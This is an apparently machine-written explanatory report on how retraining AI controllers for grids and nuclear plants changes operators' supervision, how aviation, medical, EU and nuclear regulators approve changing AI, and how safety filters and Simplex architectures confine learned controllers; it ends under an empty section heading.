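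People's reports about an update can also differ from their behavior. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) ran experiments in which online participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on loans. Halfway through, the AI's explanations changed to varying degrees, but its recommendations were the same whichever explanations people saw. Participants noticed the changes, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that this affected how often they followed the advice. In the loan task, where participants had some prior knowledge, their stated trust and satisfaction shifted with how well the new explanations matched what they already believed.

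An operator who reports trusting a retrained controller may supervise it no differently from one who distrusts it. A company would learn more by checking whether operators catch the controller's mistakes than by asking whether they trust it.

### When old habits cause errors

The NRC's criteria for modified plants already cover negative transfer, the harm caused when operators apply old habits to new equipment. In *Interface changes causing accidents*, Besnard and Cacitti (2005) explain that experts are prone to it because reusing a familiar procedure saves mental effort and usually works well enough, so people tend to fit known solutions to new problems. They argue that a change at work can cause accidents when operators mistake a new device for one they know.

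After a controller is retrained, operators have good reason to think it is the device they know, because the screens, buttons and procedures are the same. Most of what they have learned still applies, such as how to lower a voltage and which substations cause trouble, and each success makes the controller seem more familiar.

Ordinary software upgrades also disrupt practised users. *The cognitive costs of upgrades* attributes part of the burden to negative transfer and to actions that have become automatic, and reviews studies in which people disliked changes to the interface. But someone who can't find a menu item at least knows that something has changed. An operator waiting for a warning sign that the new version no longer produces may not find out until a mistake has taken effect. (The Boeing 737 MAX is aviation's best-known case of new software acting behind familiar controls.)

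Retraining can make an operator's habit fail by changing only the timing. If the crew routinely makes a three-minute call to the neighbouring grid before taking over, and a new version leaves only two minutes, the routine is too slow. A written test of the operators' knowledge of the grid would not reveal the problem.

Returning to the old version might not undo the harm at once. Operators who had spent a month learning to act within two minutes might now intervene too early and interrupt a controller that would have recovered by itself. The size of this effect in a control room is unknown, but the possibility gives companies a reason to consider how a rollback would affect the crew.

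### When retraining helps the crew

Retraining can also reduce operators' work. Suppose the crew of the invented January controller assigns one operator to watch it whenever a line is out of service. If a new version handles outages correctly and makes no new errors elsewhere, that operator is free to help with the outage itself. The compatible update in Bansal and colleagues' experiment was of this general kind, and people performed better with it. Freezing a controller to protect the crew's habits would also keep the faults that made some of those habits necessary.

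Even this crew needs to know about the change. Otherwise, the operators may keep taking over during outages as a workaround, which could introduce errors if their manual control is now worse than the controller's.

Telling operators that a controller has been updated may help, but it can also mislead them. Solomon and colleagues cite research by Pareek and others in which telling people about an update helped restore trust after an AI had failed. More trust improves supervision only if the new version warrants it. Wang and Yin mention earlier work in which novices expected AI models to correct their errors and improve on their own. People who expect this might watch less closely when told of an update.

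Hatherley calls the underlying difficulty "update opacity", meaning that users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. He considers explanations that compare versions, regular reports on changes to the model, and compatible retraining, and finds that each has significant limitations or risks. Microsoft considers explanations necessary when compatibility would reduce accuracy too much.

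Whether an explanation can restore a crew's performance probably depends on how the new errors are distributed. If all 30 negative flips in the 1,000-case example occurred on sunny middays, engineers could tell the crew to watch the controller closely then, and that one sentence might replace much of the operators' retraining. If the 30 had nothing recognisable in common, engineers could tell the crew little more than that the controller sometimes makes new mistakes. Sheng and Lu found no dependable warning sign, which is discouraging, but they studied language models on general tests. Errors on a grid may cluster more, because the season, the time of day and the state of the lines affect so many situations at once.

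### Would a trained crew do better?

None of these experiments used a control room crew. Bansal and colleagues' participants were crowd workers, and Solomon and colleagues' participants typically finished in about 25 minutes. Trained operators have alarms, procedures and colleagues to help them notice a mistake, and they understand the process. An operator who sees a controller disconnect a reactor while the voltage is already too high can recognise the error without any expectations about that version of the controller.

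Wang and Yin's review offers some support for this. In earlier research, people with enough expertise in a subject adjusted their trust as they watched an AI's performance, while explanations sometimes led people with little knowledge to rely on it too much. Crews will therefore probably cope better with obvious errors than the participants did. Their advantage is smaller when an error looks reasonable, or when they must start watching before it happens.

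Experience can also work against operators. Bansal and colleagues' participants had 75 rounds to form habits, whereas an operator may have supervised the same controller for years. Besnard and Cacitti suggest that well-practised people will keep using procedures that have served them well. A crew is also busy with other work and may see little evidence of whether the controller was right. For example, a poor switching decision does no visible harm if demand falls a few minutes later. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reviews research by Lu and Yin showing that when people get little feedback about an AI's performance, they fall back on rules of thumb, which can make them rely on it too much or too little.

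The experiments are therefore better evidence that incompatible updates can harm supervision than of how much harm they would do on a grid. The recovery seen in them is also hard to apply to a control room, because it depended on participants seeing errors often. The invented July voltage controller makes only about one error a month, so a company would need 11 months to see as many errors as one participant saw in the 75 rounds after the update. If five crews shared the shifts equally, each would need about four and a half years, and with monthly retraining those errors would come from many versions of the controller.

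## How do regulators approve AI that will change?

A grid or pipeline company can install a retrained controller without asking its regulator, and a nuclear plant can sometimes do the same under 10 CFR 50.59. Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and AI products have had to deal more directly with products that change after approval. They can approve one frozen version and review each replacement separately, approve a plan of future changes along with the first version, or leave updates to the company and require a new assessment only after a substantial change.

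The choice matters most when updates are frequent. Suppose the transmission company in the invented case needed approval for every monthly version of its controller, and each review took three months. By the time a version entered service, its newest data would be three months old and three later versions would be waiting. Approving a plan in advance would remove the wait, but the regulator would have to judge changes the company might make months later. If only substantial changes needed a new assessment, someone would have to decide every month whether the latest change was substantial.

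### Aviation: approving a frozen version

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes learned AI, which finishes its training before it enters service and then stays the same, from learning AI, which keeps changing as it operates. A controller that learns online is learning AI. A frozen controller is learned AI, and so is each version of a controller that engineers retrain offline.

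Test results for a version that stays fixed after training will still describe it a month later. Engineers would also need evidence about the learning process for AI that keeps learning while in use.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set a similar limit. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that engineers train offline and freeze before approval, but excludes online learning. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation.

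Under this approach, version six of the invented voltage controller would need its own evidence, however similar it was to version five. Crews would also have a fixed version to practise with. Freezing a version makes a crew test possible but doesn't require anyone to run one. EASA's concept paper includes human-factors objectives, so applicants have to consider the AI's users as well as the model. A company might still argue that its January evidence about those users covered version six, since the screens had not changed.

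Freezing a model suits tasks that stay much the same. A model that recognises runways in camera images might work for years without retraining, because runways change little. A voltage controller on a grid that gains thousands of batteries a month would need replacing far more often, and each replacement would need a new approval.

### Medicine: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a manufacturer to make a new submission before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that often retrained its AI could therefore have to make many submissions. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the alternative, the predetermined change control plan, to a 2019 FDA proposal. Congress authorised such plans in 2022.

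The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains the three parts a plan should contain. The right-hand column of the table adapts them to the invented voltage controller.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Invented example for a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned and the performance they must reach | Retrain monthly on the last two years of data, with the same inputs and actions, and keep voltages in the band in at least 97% of test cases |
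| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and install each change, with pass marks set beforehand | Compare the new version with the old on separate test data, reject it if it misses the target, and notify crews before installing it |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Retraining could teach the controller to rely on a faulty sensor, so engineers check the data first |

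Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without another submission. The guidance is not binding, but a device changed in breach of its authorised plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can even seize it. A manufacturer may decide not to make a planned change. If the July retraining failed its tests, a company with such a plan could keep the June version.

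The FDA recommends that test data be independent of training data and generally come from different sites. A manufacturer can test its software at hospitals that supplied no training data, but a transmission company has only one grid, so it would have to use different dates or simulated events. Dates close together share the same equipment and similar weather, which would make the test easier to pass.

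### What a change plan leaves out

The FDA's guidance covers both automatic and manual software updates, so it does not rule out online learning. But *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

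If grid regulators adopted the same limits, a plan for monthly retraining would not allow a company to turn an advisory controller into one that acts alone, or a vendor to replace the language model behind a control room assistant with its next model.

US law also guards against one kind of gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before those changes. This resembles comparing version six of a controller with the validated baseline instead of with version five. The rule does not apply when a manufacturer updates the original device under its plan.

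### Informing users and testing them

The modification protocol has four headings: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. User tests have no heading of their own, but a manufacturer can include them in its performance evaluation.

If a change to the model or the user interface could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer needs either a new submission or an authorised plan that covers the change. Retraining that doesn't change the screens but makes the device harder to supervise could also meet this threshold, provided that the manufacturer notices the effect.

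The FDA gives more attention to informing users. The labelling should tell them that the device has an authorised plan for updates and that these may change its performance, inputs or use. With each update, the manufacturer should describe what has changed and how well the device now performs. A grid operator reading such a label would learn that version six existed and perhaps that it kept voltages in the band more often. The label would help the operator take over only if it also described the new version's mistakes.

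In 2021, the FDA and the Canadian and UK medical regulators issued principles for good machine-learning practice that support a broader aim. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* quotes one of them: "focus is placed on the performance of the human-AI team". Developers do not have to follow these principles.

An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, shows what a manufacturer might check in practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the software's developers updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, which are the shares of people with and without the disease, respectively, whom the software classifies correctly. The developers kept each patient's data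 in a single set, so that no patient appeared in both training and testing. They also checked that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

A subgroup check would be valuable for a grid controller. In the earlier invented example, the July version made half as many errors as the January one, but all of them occurred on sunny middays. The July version would pass a test of overall accuracy but fail one that counted sunny middays separately, because errors there had risen from none to ten. The engineers would have to choose sunny middays as a subgroup before they knew that errors would move there. Even then, they would learn where the crew needed new habits, but not whether the crew had acquired them.

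Few manufacturers use change plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and concluded that unidentified barriers remain.

Of the 43 devices with a plan, Dabek and colleagues found that 74% reported how users would be notified of updates. Of these, 70% used changes to labelling or instructions, 33% used messages in the interface, and many used more than one method. The method would matter in a control room, where an operator on a night shift is more likely to see a message on the screen than a revision to the manual.

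### The EU: reassessing substantial changes

The EU's AI Act regulates AI largely according to its use. One of the Act's high-risk categories covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure. This category does not include oil pipelines.

Some grid controllers may fall outside it too. The Act's introductory text describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A leak detector on a gas pipeline fits this description, but a controller that adjusts voltages all day is harder to classify because the grid may depend on it for ordinary operation.

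Before a high-risk system enters service, its provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are exempt. This exemption expressly covers systems that continue to learn in service, so the Act combines reassessment with something like the FDA's change plans.

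One requirement is that people can oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limitations and being able to intervene. Retraining that cut the time operators have to take over from ten minutes to three could therefore be a substantial modification, even if every screen stayed the same. This is one interpretation of "substantial modification", not an official ruling.

Whether a retrained version needs a new assessment depends largely on what the provider wrote in the first one. If the documentation for the invented controller said only that the company would retrain it every month on recent data, the company could argue that it had foreseen version six and needed no new assessment. If the company had also promised that every version would leave the crew at least eight minutes to correct a mistake, a version that left three would break that promise. *Governing medical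 AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how much detail is necessary, and treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model to follow.

For infrastructure, the provider normally carries out the assessment without an outside body. A grid company that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on that duty. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not require a simulator test with crews, so a company might try to show effective oversight with design documents and training records alone.

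The Act originally set these high-risk duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for infrastructure and the other listed uses.

### Nuclear regulators are still deciding

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warn in a joint paper that evidence about a changing AI system can quickly become obsolete. The paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and the regulators set no interval or threshold for testing such a system again. Each regulator makes its own decisions, so approval in one country would not guarantee approval in the others.

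For some systems, the regulators come close to recommending a change plan. If an AI has considerable autonomy but its failure would have little effect on safety, they expect its owner to maintain it under a predetermined process for controlling changes and giving notice of them, but they do not describe what that process should contain. If a failure could seriously affect safety and people may not have time to check the AI's output, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to limit the damage.

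The three regulators give more detailed advice about training than the FDA does in its outline of a change plan. Operators may need to learn how to identify the AI's failures, take control from it and restore it afterwards. The regulators suggest designing training programmes that companies can adapt as the AI evolves. Retraining the AI could affect any of these skills. For example, if a new version of a voltage controller could resume work only after the voltage had been steady for some time, operators would have to learn a new rule for handing control back.

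The regulators also warn that operators may come to trust a reliable system completely and stop monitoring it, which would make them an ineffective backup. Adapting the training to each version would not reveal whether this had happened. A crew test might, but the regulators do not say which updates would need one.

The Southwest Research Institute reviewed more than 500 regulatory guides for the NRC and found similar potential gaps in 71. Nuclear Engineering International describes eight categories of gap. The main source of conflict was text that assumes a person will perform an action, such as a periodic test, that AI might perform instead.

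One category covers training and human factors. If AI took over some of the operators' work, it was unclear whether they should be trained only on the controls they still operated, and whether the AI should have a switch for handing control to them. Training only on those controls would leave out an important part of supervising a controller, which is judging when to take over. Another category covers tests before a plant starts operating, and AI may need more of this testing than other equipment. None of the eight categories deals specifically with retraining, which could make those test results out of date.

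The NRC says the review, published in October 2024, found the existing framework "generally sufficient", with some areas needing clarification or guidance. The agency's web pages now call AI "super intelligence (SI)". According to NRC's *Super Intelligence*, the change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, and both terms refer to the same technologies.

*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) describes nine options that an NRC working group then considered for filling the gaps. The group preferred five forms of guidance: a technical report, a research letter, interim guidance for staff, a desk guide and a single regulatory guide for all AI. Its least preferred options were writing new rules, changing nothing, relying on outside standards and revising the existing guides one by one. Each part of the agency would choose the form that suited its work. For example,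 a desk guide might help an inspector examine a retrained controller, but a company planning the retraining would also need to know what evidence the NRC expected.

Much of the work since then has concerned AI that monitors equipment. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise in which Argonne National Laboratory supplied a representative AI safety application and Sandia National Laboratories worked on a way to evaluate it. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a March 2026 session on the draft report. An international project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed a mock safety case for AI that monitors plants in real time, according to *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026).

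In February 2026 the NRC published a report on matching the depth of a review to the risk of a monitoring system. Reviewers would consider how much the monitored component matters to safety, how well proven the technology is, what would happen if the system failed, and whether it describes, diagnoses or predicts faults. In May the agency was still developing a framework for those monitoring systems that use machine learning.

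These four factors could also help reviewers decide how closely to examine a controller, but they do not measure how much a new version differs from the last one or whether a crew can supervise it. Retraining also makes it harder to judge whether the technology is proven, because a new version can use a proven method and still have no track record of its own.

### The case for flexibility and its critics

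One reason for flexibility is that delaying an update can do harm. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. Similarly, a grid crew still using a controller trained before a surge in home batteries might face mistakes that engineers had already corrected in a version awaiting approval.

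Detailed rules could also discourage companies from developing AI. The Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status report on regulatory criteria* favours guidance over new nuclear regulations because guidance would encourage development without adding regulatory uncertainty. At an NRC workshop in 2024, the Nuclear Energy Institute also argued for a flexible framework. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records that industry representatives asked for regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies and the NRC could work through the problems of safety-related AI together.

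Flexible rules can create uncertainty. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Dennis describes federal regulations as "fairly flexible enough" to adapt to AI, but finds it harder to verify that a system is explainable enough to meet them. He later told the NRC's September 2025 workshop that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to judge whether an application is complete. A company that retrained its controller monthly could face that problem each time.

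Flexible approval also relies heavily on the company's own tests, because it lets the company install any version that passes them. The three nuclear regulators write that no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail, and that existing ways of checking software may not find all the errors in AI. A version could therefore pass the company's tests and still contain errors.

Gerke and colleagues argue in *The need for a system view* (2020) that regulators should assess the whole system rather than just the product, because the safety of medical AI depends on the people and organisations that use it. A regulator that looked only at the software would have approved the invented July controller, even though more errors took effect on the grid than before.

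A change plan could meet this objection if its pass marks included the crew's performance. For example, the transmission company's plan might allow it to install most new versions after software tests alone, but require a simulator trial with crews for any version that gave them less time to take over. The regulator could approve that condition once, in January, and only the updates that needed a trial would be delayed.

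## Can fixed limits make one validation enough?

A change plan controls which new versions a company may install. Engineers can also put conventional software between the controller and the equipment, so that no version can push the plant outside fixed limits. If the company validated those limits once, it might be able to retrain the controller within them as often as it liked.

Suppose the invented transmission company installs a safety filter that blocks any action that would move a voltage more than 5% from its normal value. Engineers test the filter in January, and crews run their scenarios with it switched on. In July the filter is unchanged, and it holds version six of the controller to the same limits as version one.

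### The case for confinement

Bye gives a version of this argument for nuclear plants. His example is a machine-learning controller that regulates the level of a tank in a chemical plant, where a standard controller could not. Using such a controller in a nuclear plant would require showing what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. Confining the controller to a few inputs and outputs lets engineers test it thoroughly for its intended use, which addresses the first two points. Back-up safety systems address the consequences. The safety claim can then rest on those conventional systems rather than on the AI.

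Bye's argument extends easily to retraining, which Bye does not discuss. Retraining the tank controller changes when it opens the valve, but the valve can still only open and close. If a separate system shuts the plant down when the tank level is high, however the valve has moved, the evidence for that system is as good after retraining as before.

Bye also writes that validation requirements "should not change based on the content of the technology". On this view, a regulator should not demand extra crew tests merely because a neural network has replaced ordinary code. By the same principle, if a conventional controller that made the operators' task more demanding could need a new crew test under the NRC's criteria for modified plants, so should a retrained one that had the same effect. Bye wants companies to base their requirements on what users do with a system, and to test human-AI teams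 before putting them into service. He leaves open what criteria determine when a system counts as confined.

### Switching to a trusted controller

One way to confine a controller is the Simplex architecture. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, presented it as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running, and demonstrated it on a semiconductor manufacturing process. Engineers have since applied it to deep learning, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

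A Simplex system has a high-performance controller, which can be a learned one, a simple baseline controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. It works in four steps:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where the action would take the plant, and checks whether the baseline controller could still keep the plant safe from there. The states from which it could do so form the "recoverable region".
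3. If the plant would stay in that region, the action goes ahead. If not, the baseline controller takes over.
4. The learned controller gets control back once the plant is comfortably inside the region again.

Engineers prove in advance that the baseline controller keeps the plant safe from every state in the region, and the proof doesn't involve the learned controller. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, can therefore say that their method enforces a safety specification "for any possible advanced controller". This proof is the best support for validating the limits only once, because it covers versions of the learned controller that don't exist yet.

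In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested the method on a simulated local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The system had to keep the solar panels' output voltage within 3% of 480 volts. The learned controller reached the target voltage in about 30% less time than the baseline. When the researchers replaced it with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage, the monitor switched to the baseline about three time steps before the voltage would have passed the limit. Their design can also retrain the learned controller while the baseline is in charge.

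Three of those time steps last about nine milliseconds. No crew could act in that time, so the automatic switch replaces the crew's takeover. The operators then have to notice that a different controller is running the equipment and work out why.

Simplex performs worse when the proven region is smaller than it could be, because the monitor then switches to the slower baseline unnecessarily. Maderbacher and colleagues reduce these unnecessary switches by letting the software prove more states safe during operation. The safety guarantee still holds, but the timing of the switches changes. A crew could therefore see different handovers in July even if nobody had retrained the controller.

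### Correcting one action at a time

A safety filter lets the learned controller run the plant and changes only its unsafe actions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes such filters as independent of the control policy, the rule that determines the controller's actions. The same review explains that a plant can be within all its limits but in a state from which no later action can prevent a violation. The filter therefore has to keep the plant out of those states as well as within its limits.

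Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which gives a number for each state of the plant. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a voltage v with lowest and highest permitted values v_min and v_max, Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, use

h = (v − v_min)(v_max − v)

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition that each action must meet when the controller acts in steps:

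h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the state of the plant at step t, and xₜ₊₁ is its state one step later, which the filter has to predict. The number η, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, sets how much of the remaining safety margin h one action may use up. If h starts at zero or above and every action meets the condition, h never becomes negative.

When the controller proposes an action u_nom that fails the safety condition, the filter picks the nearest action that passes and is within the equipment's range. This is the action u that minimizes ‖u − u_nom‖².

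In an invented example, the permitted voltage runs from 0.95 to 1.05 times normal, and η is 0.5. The voltage is now 1.03, so h = 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.0016. After the next action h must be at least 0.0008, which allows a voltage of up to about 1.041. If any version of the controller proposes a generator setting that would produce 1.045, the filter reduces the setting until the predicted voltage is 1.041.

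### How well do the limits hold?

Albustami and colleagues tested their filter in simulation on two standard grids with conventional controllers. On the smaller grid, which has four generators, the filter kept the voltage within its limits after a sudden rise in load. Without it, the same rise pushed the voltage outside them.

The larger grid, with ten generators, was harder to keep within its voltage limits. When load rose by 15% in one second, the lowest supervised voltage fell to about 84% of normal without the filter and 92% with it, both below the 95% limit. These percentages are converted from the paper's barrier values. The filter could not do better because the researchers had capped how far it could adjust the generators. When load rose by 20%, the unfiltered simulation ended in voltage collapse after 2.6 seconds. The filtered grid did not collapse, but its voltage also left the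 permitted band.

The method also has practical limits. Its theory does not cover equipment that reaches a hard stop or has a dead band. Preparing the calculations for a 140-bus grid (a bus is a connection point) did not finish in a practical time, and a transmission company's grid can be far larger.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, put a filter on learned controllers that relieve overloaded lines. The filter simulated each action one step ahead and cancelled any that it predicted would overload a line. On a small test grid with one line forced out of service, an unfiltered controller kept the grid running for an average of 50 steps out of 200, and the most heavily loaded line peaked at 121% of its limit. The filter raised the average to 158 steps, but the peak was still 114%. When the filter cancelled an action,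 the controller did nothing in its place, which cannot relieve a line that is already overloaded.

A second controller, with a different design, lasted all 200 steps behind the same kind of filter, and its peak loading was 85%. The filter cancelled the first controller's actions 23.6 times per run and the second's 0.25 times, or about once every seven steps compared with once every 800. If each cancellation raised an alarm, the crew's job would be very different with each controller. Two monthly versions of one controller would probably differ less than these two designs did.

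In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested fixed limits on a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture. A language model chose new targets for the column every five minutes. Before each change took effect, a "gate" simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine constraints. If the simulation violated any of them, the gate kept the last targets it had accepted. The gate cut the worst control error at one operating point from 11.46 to 0.774.

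When the column's specified target lay right on a safety limit, the gate could make the column inoperable even if the model was behaving well. The target was on a limit in 534 of the gate's 590 interventions in the main set of tests. The gate also could not make the model good at every job. Without the gate, the model's error after disturbances was about ten times that of a conventional controller, although the model was better at moving the column to a new target.

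The study also shows how easily a model's behaviour can change while its limits stay fixed. The model sometimes abandoned its target, and the gate contained the resulting error but did not correct it. When Rosenthal changed one line of the model's instructions, the failure went from six runs in ten to none. The nine constraints were the same, but an operator who had learned to watch for the failure would have been watching for a problem that no longer occurred.

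### Do the limits stay fixed?

A filter depends on a model that predicts what each action will do. Engineers add a safety margin for errors in the model, but Kushwaha and Biron found that a margin measured with one controller can be too small for later ones. They set the margin to cover the model's error in 95% of steps. On simulated drones, it covered the error in as few as 3% of steps with later controllers. The data came from a controller whose actions varied little, so the model was accurate for those actions and poor for others.

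Collecting data with more varied actions raised the coverage to between 88% and 96%. Poor coverage does not always lead to a violation, because the errors matter only when the plant is close to a limit. But a filter that worked well with version one might be less reliable with version six if version six runs the grid closer to its limits or in ways the data did not include.

Grid engineers can build a filter from the known physics of lines and generators, which should make it less sensitive to the controller. But data drift affects physical models too. A January model that assumes little battery charging at midday will predict the wrong voltage in July. The company has to update the filter, so the limits in service will differ slightly from the ones it validated in January.

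Some designs also use learning to enforce the limits. In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) train a second policy to correct the first when a learned classifier predicts a violation, and they give only a probabilistic bound on its safety. Retraining such a system could change the limits along with the controller, so the argument for a single validation would not apply.

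### Two safe controllers, two different jobs

Even perfect voltage limits do not keep the crew's tasks the same from one version of the controller to the next. The two hypothetical versions below both keep the voltage between 0.95 and 1.05, and the same filter protects both. The crew works 12-hour shifts and needs about four minutes to take over.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Switching operations per shift | 4 | 40 |
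| Average time between them | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| Time to check them all, at two minutes each | 8 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Voltage when the controller hands over | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Spare reactors when it hands over | 2 | 0 |
| Time before the voltage passes 1.05 | 5 minutes | 1 minute |

With version A, an operator can check every switching operation and will probably notice an odd one. With version B, the crew must either spend more than a tenth of the shift checking operations or leave most of them unchecked. Version B will also wear out equipment sooner, because voltage regulators and switched capacitor banks have finite mechanical endurance, as Hussain and colleagues note.

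The handover matters more. The voltage is then 1.03 and h is 0.0016 with either version, so the barrier function does not distinguish them. But version A leaves two reactors in reserve, while version B leaves none. Each reactor the crew switches in delays the violation by two minutes, so the crew has just enough time with version A and is three minutes too slow with version B.

With fixed limits, the filter should prevent the violation without the crew having to be fast, as long as it has enough equipment left to work with. The crew matters most when too little is left, as on Albustami and colleagues' ten-generator grid. How much is left depends partly on what the controller did earlier, and retraining can change that. Fixed limits may therefore make emergency takeovers rarer but no easier, and operators would get even less practice at them.

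### Adding limits on the crew's work

Engineers could also limit the demands on the crew by capping the number of switching operations and alarms, and by requiring the controller to hand over while the crew still has enough time to act. Any of these limits could rule out an update that looked harmless in a test of voltage alone.

Engineers could adapt Simplex to set the handover limit by treating the crew, rather than an algorithm, as the baseline controller and defining the recoverable region as the states from which a crew can regain control. If the crews in the January test needed about four minutes, the monitor might have to hand over with at least six minutes left. This proposal is not an established method. Its weakness is that engineers can prove that a simple algorithm will recover the plant but can only test a sample of crews, and eight successful trials are weak evidence of a low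 failure rate.

| Possible limit | What it would prevent | What it would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| No more than six switching operations per shift | Version B's 40 operations | Whether the crew can tell when one of the six is wrong |
| At least six minutes' warning before a handover | Version B's one-minute handover | Whether the crew understands the warning, and whether the predicted six minutes are accurate |
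| No more than five controller alarms per hour | A flood of alarms after an update | Wrong actions that raise no alarm |

These limits can conflict with the limits on voltage. On a difficult day the grid might need a seventh switching operation. If the filter blocks it, the crew has to do it by hand, so a limit meant to reduce the crew's work adds to it. If the filter allows it, the limit isn't fixed. Engineers would have to decide in advance which limit takes priority, and crews would have to know. A company could also meet the alarm limit by suppressing alarms that operators need.

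None of the three limits controls where a new version makes its mistakes. Suppose each of the hypothetical July controller's sunny-midday mistakes disconnects a reactor that the grid will need an hour later. The voltage is still normal, the switching count is low and no alarm sounds. The controller stays within all three limits, yet these mistakes are negative flips that the crew would find hard to catch.

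### Testing crews with several versions

A company could instead vary the controller during the validation. It might give crews five versions of the controller, each differing in how often it switches equipment, how it hands over control and what mistakes it makes. Some versions could come from actual retraining, and engineers could alter others on purpose. Crews would train with some versions and then face others for the first time in the test. If they did equally well with the unfamiliar ones, their skill would not depend much on knowing a particular version.

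This would treat the controller the way O'Hara and colleagues treat operators, as something that varies and that the test must sample. It would also take much longer, because eight crews each working with five versions would need 40 runs to cover a single scenario.

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) built a system that judges whether a newly trained controller is safe to install, and calibrated it on a sample of 500 other controllers. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe. It reached a decision on 88.6% of controllers. For the rest, the plant would fall back on conventional control.

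Its statistical guarantee requires new controllers to come from the same population as the 500. Jang and colleagues list non-stationary training, in which the training process changes over time, as one thing that would break this assumption. Monthly retraining on a changing grid would probably break it. A crew test would have the same problem, with far fewer versions to draw on. Even if future versions did come from the same population, and crews coped with all five versions in the test, the formula used earlier for crew trials would give a 95% upper bound of about 45% on the share of versions that crews could not handle.

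The company would therefore do better to choose extreme versions than typical ones. If crews can supervise a controller that switches equipment four times a shift and one that switches it 40 times, they can probably supervise one that switches it 20 times. This reasoning works for differences the engineers thought of, but it does not cover a version seven that makes a kind of mistake none of the five made.

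Varied practice might also lead operators to watch the grid itself more closely, because they couldn't rely on knowing how a controller behaves. That would help after any update, but they would lose some of the advantage of familiarity. The crew of the invented January controller caught most of its mistakes because they knew when to watch it, and a crew trained on five versions might catch fewer from each. Only an experiment with crews could show whether the gain outweighs the loss.

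The company could combine the two approaches. If fixed limits guaranteed at least six minutes' warning and at most six switching operations per shift, crews would not need to practise with anything like version B, and the company could use its simulator time for different kinds of mistakes. Engineers would still have to check each new version for mistakes unlike any the crews had seen.

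## Which retrainings should trigger a new validation?

A company that retrains its controller every month has to look for unfamiliar mistakes every month, so it needs a mostly automated check and should bring in crews only when the results justify it. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method. Many of its parts come from software testing, medicine and aviation, but its numerical limits are only illustrations.

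### Replaying the same scenarios

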